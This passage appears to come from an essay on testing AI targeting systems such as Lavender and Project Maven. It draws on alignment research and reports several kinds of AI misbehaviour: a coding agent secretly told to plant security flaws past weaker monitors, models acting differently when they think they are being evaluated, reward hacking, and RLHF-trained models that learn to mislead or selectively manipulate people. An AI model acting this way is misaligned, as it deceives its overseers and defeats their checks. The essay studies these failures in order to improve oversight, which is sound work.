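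A senior officer defended the practice by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right, since grief and anger could well make a person's judgment worse than the software's. But to know that, the army would have had to draw a second sample from targets that people had nominated and check it in the same way, and none of the reports mentions such a sample.

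Another source argued that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant, and that officers should save their effort for senior commanders. This is reasonable if a mistake about a junior suspect does less harm. But two of Abraham's sources said the army allowed strikes on junior operatives that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. When a strike may kill that many bystanders, the target's rank is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do.

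### Choosing a better sample

A force could instead sample according to expected harm. Suppose it has 1,000 nominated targets, 100 of them in occupied apartment buildings, and time to check 300. A simple random sample would include only about 30 of those 100. Reviewers could check all 100, then 200 of the other 900.

If they find 15 errors among the apartment targets and five among the other 200, they have stopped all 15 of the most dangerous mistakes, whereas a simple random sample would have caught four or five. They must still weight the results before quoting an error rate for the list. Twenty errors in 300 checks looks like 6.7%, but the apartment targets are a tenth of the list and a third of the sample. The weighted estimate is

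$$0.1 \times 15\% + 0.9 \times 2.5\% = 3.75\%$$

This approach relies on the collateral damage estimate to identify the dangerous targets. If the estimate lists an apartment building as empty, reviewers will probably skip it.

Reviewers can find a rare fault with fewer checks by sampling the entries where it is most likely. An error like the one at Minab might affect one target in 1,000 overall but one in 20 among old entries for buildings at the edge of a base. Checking about 60 of those entries would give a 95% chance of finding an example, while sampling from the whole list would take about 3,000 checks. This works only if somebody already suspects the fault, which is a good reason to keep a record of past mistakes.

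A force needs to check both a random sample of targets and a sample of difficult ones, because the two serve different purposes. Williams and colleagues compared predictions about AI misbehaviour based on randomly selected real conversations with predictions based on prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they had caused problems before. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed substantially, predictions from the random conversations had the direction of change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions from the difficult prompts. The researchers still consider difficult cases crucial for finding rare and serious failures.

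The most useful result of a spot-check may be a list of the ways the system goes wrong. Once analysts know that Lavender confuses people with the same name, they can compare identity numbers for every nomination. If it flags people with second-hand phones, they can check when the phone changed hands. These checks take far less time than a full investigation and cover the whole list. Abraham's sources say the army required only one check, that the target was male, which would have caught few of the errors they described.

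### Repeating the test

A test result describes the system and the conditions at the time of the test. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics. Repeated adjustment can make this worse by fitting the model too closely to the test location. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

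Performance can also change while a system is in use, because the enemy moves, people replace their phones, and officers adjust the threshold. Viveros Álvarez argues that an advertised success rate can be deceptive because some systems keep learning from new data, which changes the rate.

Checking a small sample each day would help, but a change in the error rate would take time to detect. Suppose the usual rate is 10%, it doubles overnight, and reviewers check 30 nominations a day. They would expect three errors on a normal day and six after the change. But they would also find six or more by chance on about one normal day in fourteen, so one bad day wouldn't be enough to show that the rate had changed. Over a week they would expect 42 errors instead of 21, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. By then, a system producing 100 nominations a day would have produced 700 at the higher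 error rate.

The test also has to reproduce the conditions of use. The largest error in Williams and colleagues' forecasts for one model concerned a kind of cheating they call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The error arose mainly because the software environment in the test differed from the one the public used, rather than because of the conversations they had sampled. A targeting system could likewise do well on archived images and poorly on live feeds that arrive late or incomplete.

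### Thresholds that respond to mistakes

A force could also let errors set the threshold. In Overman and Bayati's method, a main AI system proposes several actions and rates their usefulness. Weaker overseers score each action, and the method penalises those whose scores differ most from the scores of a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing. A number λ sets how heavily this penalty counts. After each decision, the method adjusts it:

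$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here α is the error rate the operator will accept, η sets the size of the adjustments, and ℓ is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 if it didn't. If α is 5%, one harmful action raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the average error rate will settle at or below α, even if conditions change or an adversary chooses the cases.

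The test used 300 programming problems. A coding agent produced three solutions to each, and about half the time it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models reviewed every solution, each seeing only the proposed change and four random files. Without oversight, the flawed solution went through in 55% of cases. With oversight set to a 5% target, it went through in 5.0%.

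The agent solved 29% of the problems without oversight but only 14.3% with the 5% target, barely more than the 12% it solved by always using its least thorough solution.

For targeting, λ could set the minimum score a nomination needs, with "don't strike" as the fallback. Lavender's threshold reportedly fell when commanders wanted more targets. A threshold tied to mistakes would instead rise after a week with many mistakes, regardless of how many targets headquarters wanted.

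The guarantee depends on someone recording the mistakes, because an unrecorded error counts as a success. If investigators discover only half of the wrong strikes, the method will hold the recorded error rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%. If they discover none, λ will keep falling and the system will become steadily less cautious.

Delay also weakens the guarantee. When results arrive up to *D* decisions late, the limit on the average error rate after *t* decisions rises by about *D*/*t*. At 100 decisions a day, a week's delay raises the limit by about seven percentage points after 100 days, though the actual error rate could be much lower.

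Analysts could avoid both problems by thoroughly investigating a random sample of nominations before any strike and feeding the results into the system. Nobody would have to die for an error to be detected. The guarantee would then apply only to disagreement with the analysts, so it would not cover mistakes they shared with the software.

Even then, the method controls only an average, so it could meet a 5% target while all the errors fell on one neighbourhood. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should accompany checks on individual actions. The fallback may also cause harm, since letting a rocket launcher escape can lead to deaths.

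### Testing the staff and the tempo

The tests so far measure which targets the software nominates, but the important outcome is which of those targets the force strikes. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led geopolitics work at OpenAI, and Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of international law, argue in *Testing the Limits* that evaluators should test the whole arrangement: the model, its data and interface, the operators, the command structure, and the speed at which outputs become decisions. They object that AI companies mostly test their models in controlled settings, which reveal little about tired people working under time pressure in a hierarchy.

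Suppose software makes 1,000 nominations and 100 are wrong. If an unhurried staff catches half of the wrong ones and rejects none of the right ones, 5.3% of the approved targets are wrong. If the same staff works ten times as fast and catches only ten of the wrong ones, the figure rises to 9.1%. A test of the software alone would show 90% accuracy in both cases.

Testers could measure how many bad target nominations reviewers catch by planting known errors in an exercise with real staff, a realistic queue and the expected wartime pace. If the staff caught 50 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate would be roughly 40% to 60%. Testers could then repeat the exercise, doubling the pace each time, until checking stopped working. The planted errors would have to include the kinds that occur in practice, because reviewers who spot a misplaced coordinate may still miss a school in an old naval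 building.

Officers may take more care during an exercise when they know that somebody is counting their mistakes. AI researchers know this problem well, and Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. A fairer test would have the software nominate targets during real operations while staff reviewed them at full speed, with no strikes allowed on its recommendations. This would also answer Human Rights Watch's objection that forces should not learn how a system behaves by using it against real people.

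Speed alone is a poor measure of success. Shoker and Dorsey cite a Pentagon report that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% during an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the figure, and even if it is right, it doesn't show whether the information was more accurate. The report also records that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, which developed the tool, shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025, leaving fewer people to check whether accuracy improved.

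Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that AI targeting systems can operate within the law, instead of waiting for others to find evidence of harm. Human Rights Watch goes further and calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states put safeguards in place. Supporters of the technology can fairly reply that no army has ever proved its human targeting process to this standard. That is also a reason to test both processes with the same planted errors.

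Human Rights Watch says that simulations and field tests give only a partial picture, so proof can't mean certainty. A force could still state in advance which kinds of target, region, threshold, number of reviewers and daily volume it had tested. If it tested a staff at 100 nominations a day and a commander later asks for 1,000, the staff should test again or refuse the extra 900.

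## Finding out after a strike whether the approval was right

Planted errors show how well a staff catches the mistakes that testers thought of. To learn how well it catches other mistakes, a force has to find out what was at the places it considered striking. Alignment researchers usually get this ground truth from an answer key, but militaries have to go and look, mostly from the air.

### How a military assesses its own strikes

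US combat assessment mainly checks whether the weapon had its intended effect. Even that is hard in a large campaign, and the Defense Department's report to Congress on the 1991 Gulf War called damage assessment in that war "slow and inadequate". Staff use a separate process to decide whether civilians died. In *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal describe how that process worked at the air base in Qatar that directed the American-led coalition's air war against Islamic State.

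After a strike, pilots and other staff watched the video. If they saw signs of civilians, they began a "credibility assessment" to judge whether the strike had more likely than not killed any. Before assessing an allegation from outside, staff searched the coalition's log for a strike near that time and place. They dismissed most of these allegations at this stage because they found no such strike or thought the details too vague.

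Nearly all the evidence in this process came from the force that had dropped the bomb. According to Consistent Life's *Seeing War's Victims* (2022), a blog's summary of a later New York Times investigation, only one of 1,311 credibility assessments included a visit to the site, and only two included interviews with people who had been there. The unit that carried out a strike often assessed it too. Full investigations went only a little further. Center for Civilians in Conflict's *In Search of Answers* analysed 228 of them, and The Intercept (2020) reports that the military had inspected the site in only 16% of those reviewed. The coalition blamed danger and lack of access, which is a fair explanation for places that Islamic State still held.

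The strike on Basim Razzo's home in Mosul shows how an assessment can repeat the approver's mistake. On 20 September 2015, coalition aircraft destroyed his house and his brother's next door, killing his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition posted a video of the strike online that day, describing it as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. The strike looked successful in the video because both buildings disappeared in smoke.

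Khan and Gopal later obtained part of the internal investigation. A source had described the houses as an Islamic State command centre, apparently confusing them with a nearby compound that the group had abandoned. A drone then filmed the property for a total of 95 minutes. The footage showed no weapons, but the analysts reasoned that Islamic State hides them. They also saw no women or children outdoors, although women in Mosul rarely went out and most of the filming took place in the afternoon heat. Anyone who watched the strike video with the same assumptions would have counted the four people killed as fighters.

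The Washington Times (2022) reports that a study by RAND, a research institute, found that intelligence staff concentrate on the enemy, which leaves few resources for understanding where civilians are. The study also found that the records used to assess civilian harm can be incomplete.

### Visiting 103 strike sites

Khan and Gopal chose three areas of northern Iraq that government forces had retaken: the centres of the towns of Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood in eastern Mosul. They visited the sites of all 103 airstrikes they could identify from the period of Islamic State rule. If they had started from complaints, they would have found mostly strikes that had killed civilians, so they could not have estimated how common such strikes were.

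At each site they tried to find out what the bomb had hit. They went door to door, interviewed hundreds of witnesses, compared satellite images from before and after the strike, and searched the rubble for bomb fragments and for weapons or literature that fighters might have left. They checked every reported death with local administrators, security forces or health officials. More than 100 sets of coordinates that informants had passed on as suspected Islamic State sites also helped them see what else had been nearby.

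Air Force analysts then compared the 103 locations with the coalition's log. Thirty were within 50 metres of a recorded strike, and six of those strikes had killed at least 21 civilians in total. Sixty-five were within 600 metres of a recorded strike, and 15 of those strikes had killed at least 54 civilians in total. At either distance, about one strike in five had killed a civilian. By the coalition's own count, 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes had killed civilians, or one in 157.

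Khan and Gopal used the wider distance because the log was unreliable. In the log, the nearest strike to Qaiyara's water plant was 600 metres away, but the coalition itself had posted a video of a direct hit on the plant. Staff who dismissed an allegation because the log showed nothing nearby could easily have been wrong.

The sample had only 30 strikes, six of them deadly, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 37%. Even 9% is about 15 times the coalition's figure. A more serious problem is that all three areas were built-up, while the coalition's 14,000 strikes presumably included many on open ground. Khan and Gopal argue that their sample is conservative because it leaves out western Mosul and everything after December 2016, when more ground commanders gained the power to call in strikes. They may be right, but the sample still doesn't justify applying "one in five" to the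 whole campaign.

Comparing the two counts for a single town avoids most of this difficulty. In central Qaiyara, 13 of 40 airstrikes killed 43 civilians, while the coalition had acknowledged one civilian death in or near the town. Iraqi aircraft may have carried out some of the strikes, but Iraq had acknowledged no deaths there.

The reasons for the deaths matter more than the number when judging approvals. In about a third of the deadly strikes, civilians had been close to a real Islamic State target. In about half, or roughly one in ten of all the strikes, Khan and Gopal could find no such target nearby. The one-in-ten figure is a rough guide to how many approved targets were wrong. It could be too high, because fighters may have left without a trace, or too low, because it leaves out strikes that destroyed an empty house by mistake.

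Some of these nominations were correct when they were first made. An Iraqi official told the reporters that he had seen a mortar under some trees near Qaiyara's rail yard and sent in the coordinates. By the time the coalition struck, the fighters had moved the mortar. The strikes killed five members of a family living nearby.

### Somalia after Project Maven

All the strikes in that sample took place before Project Maven's image-recognition software reached Iraq, so they give some idea of how people did without it. Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. Namir Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), published by The Intercept and Airwars in November, tries to compare the two years on either side of that date. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven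 Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for roughly two-thirds of the rise in deaths. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The rest of the rise reflects deadlier strikes, but the evidence for this is thin. One in seven is about nine strikes out of 64, and one in five is about 31 out of 153, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

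American policy had also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that the military could now attack anyone it considered a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, not only members who threatened the United States, and that fewer agencies had to vet a target. One would expect these changes to lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths, with or without new software.

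The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes made under both sets of rules. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven would be fairer but would leave few strikes to compare. A convincing answer would require knowing which strikes used Maven, which is classified.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He is right, but the headline might lead a reader to assume that Maven made individual strikes more harmful, and the same data don't show that either. Maven may well have contributed to the number of strikes, since finding more targets was one of its purposes. That would fit Shereshevsky and Shany's argument that software removes a practical limit on bombing.

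Official records would not settle whether an approval was right. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports that US Africa Command claimed its more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 had killed no civilians, on the same day that Amnesty International alleged 14 deaths in five of them. Experts told The Intercept that under the looser standards the military might count more dead civilians as combatants, so the policy could have increased civilian deaths while lowering the official count. Airwars' figures are also imperfect because they depend on which strikes people report. Hiiraan Online published a warning that careless use of the data can lead to mistaken conclusions about whether the American campaign is escalating.

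Maven's part in one Syrian strike is known, but the identity of the victims is still disputed. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat said that he and the two friends who died were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from Manson's book.

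### What nobody learns from a rejected nomination

After a strike, somebody could visit the site, but when an officer rejects a nomination, usually nobody checks whether the rejection was right. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper about decisions such as bail. A court can find out whether a defendant would commit another crime only if the judge releases that person.

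Selective labels make it hard to compare reviewers. In the earlier example, a staff received 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, and approved 50 wrong targets and 810 right ones. A much more timid staff might approve 25 wrong targets and 405 right ones from the same list. In both cases 5.8% of the approved targets are wrong, so even perfect investigations of every strike would give the two staffs the same score. But the second staff rejected 495 good targets, while the first rejected only 90.

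Strike records also make the software look more accurate than it is. In this example, it is right on 90% of its nominations, but the strike record shows 94% because reviewers have already removed some of its mistakes. If a commander takes the 94% as the software's own accuracy and drops the review to save time, the error rate rises from 5.8% to 10%.

Researchers studying bail partly get around the problem by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others. A force could do the same if it assigned nominations to officers at random. Suppose a lenient officer approves 900 out of 1,000 and a strict one approves 600, and investigators later find that 10% of each officer's approved targets were wrong. Then about 10% of the strict officer's 300 extra rejections were also wrong targets, so the extra strictness did not improve accuracy. If only 5% of the strict officer's approved targets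 were wrong, the extra rejections must have included about 60 wrong targets.

This comparison still doesn't cover nominations that both officers would reject. To check those, somebody has to investigate a sample of rejected targets, which are in one respect easier to investigate than approved ones because their buildings haven't been destroyed.

### Letting experts grade the result

Alignment researchers also need cases with known answers. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment now called sandwiching. Researchers pick a subject on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get good answers out of the model using the oversight method being tested. The experts cannot help, but they grade the answers at the end.

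Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants chatted with an unreliable model to answer exam questions and questions about stories they had too little time to read. The experiment used existing answer keys in place of the experts. People and the model together did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from this experiment.

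A sandwiching experiment for targeting could use old nominations from an area that investigators can now enter. The researchers would include both approved and rejected nominations and remove all evidence dated after the original decision. Officers would judge the nominations with the software's help, under a realistic time limit. Some officers would also get a written critique or a list of separate claims to check. Investigators who had visited the sites would grade the decisions.

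Because the rejected nominations are included, this would measure both how many wrong targets the officers catch and how many right ones they mistakenly reject. The investigators would need better evidence than the officers or the software had, but they wouldn't need to be cleverer. In this respect targeting is easier to oversee than a superhuman AI, because there may eventually be no experts who can grade the AI's outputs.

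The cases would not be entirely typical, though. They would come from places the enemy had lost, often months or years earlier, and fighters might have removed the evidence as they left. An officer who does well on cases from Mosul in 2016 may do worse against an enemy who hides differently.

### When software learns from mistaken approval

Sending investigators to the sites of past strikes is expensive, whereas a headquarters approves targets every day. Developers could therefore be tempted to use the headquarters' decisions as training data, marking each approved nomination as right and each rejected one as wrong.

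With the first staff's decisions, 50 of the 860 nominations marked "right" would actually be wrong. The rejections would be much less reliable, since 90 of the 140 nominations marked "wrong" would be good targets. Random mistakes might only slow the software's learning, but the 50 wrong targets are the kinds that reviewers find hardest to recognise. Bowkis and colleagues warn that training on approval would preserve such mistakes.

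Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, then checked those decisions against known correct answers.

Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks, although nobody had instructed them to mislead people. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about stories and by 18.3 points on programming problems. On the stories, the trained model learned to select or invent supporting evidence. In programming, it wrote faulty code that was harder to read and passed the tests people wrote for it.

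With the larger of these two effects, the first staff would approve about 74 of the 100 wrong targets instead of 50. The share of wrong targets on its approved list would rise from 5.8% to 8.4%, and its overall approval rate would rise from 86% to 88%. A headquarters that judged the software by how often officers agreed with it would think the new version was better.

The size of the effect may not carry over to officers. Wen and colleagues trained their models on automated stand-ins for human judgment rather than on thousands of live reviews. Targeting software that only ranks buildings also has less freedom than a language model to present arguments for its output, though that freedom is much greater if the software writes the target brief.

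Later work found that models can learn which people to mislead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Filtering out bad examples during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Something similar, though less extreme, could happen in a headquarters where one shift approved any target with a phone intercept attached.

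A milder version of the problem has already reached the public. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said an added training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to this behavior.

### Where independent answers could come from

Jeffrey Harrigian, the general who commanded American air forces in the region, told Khan and Gopal that his staff saw events from altitude while the reporters talked to people on the ground. Finding the truth, he said, has "got to be a combination of both." The main kinds of inquiry differ a good deal in what they can establish and how long they take. The time given for imagery is a rough guess, and the other times come from real cases.

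| Inquiry | What it can establish | Time needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New imagery from another source | Whether the building looks the way the folder describes it | Days | Who was inside |
| Monitoring of local news and social media | Who died, and when | Weeks to months | Places with little local reporting |
| Site visits and interviews | What the building was and who used it | About ten sites a month for Khan and Gopal, once the area was safe | Evidence that fighters removed, and witnesses who lie |
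| Official inquiry with access to secret files | What the approver saw, and which software was involved | Months to years | Errors the investigators share with the original reviewers |

Outside monitors can count civilian deaths accurately. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Pentagon accepted responsibility for civilian deaths in three strikes in Yemen, all of which Airwars had referred to it. The Pentagon accepted 80 deaths from an attack on a port, where Airwars had counted at least 84, and five from a strike on a house in Sanaa, where Airwars had counted three or four. The close agreement is encouraging, although the military may have relied partly on Airwars' evidence.

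This took until about 16 months after the port strike, and by then the developers of any software involved would probably have replaced it. According to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, the group also needed months to identify the victims at Minab.

Site visits are the best way to learn whether an approval was right, but they are slow. At Khan and Gopal's pace, a random sample of 300 sites would take one team two and a half years, or ten teams three months. A large military could afford ten teams. Getting access is harder, because investigators may have to wait for the fighting to end, and in a war fought entirely from the air they may never get in. Without site visits, reviewers would have to rely on monitors and new imagery, preferably for a random sample of strikes rather than only those that drew complaints.

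The United States has recently reduced its ability to do any of this. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon's components stopped funding a data platform for tracking civilian harm that had been on schedule to open in October 2025. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team fell from ten people to one. In May 2026 its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, knew of only one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used against Iran. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) raises the possibility of a partial restoration.

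Investigators also need to know what the approver knew. For each nomination, a force would have to keep the evidence it showed the approver, and record what the software contributed and the reasons for any rejection. In the Razzo case, investigators could not watch the drone video that had persuaded the analysts, because an equipment error had destroyed it.
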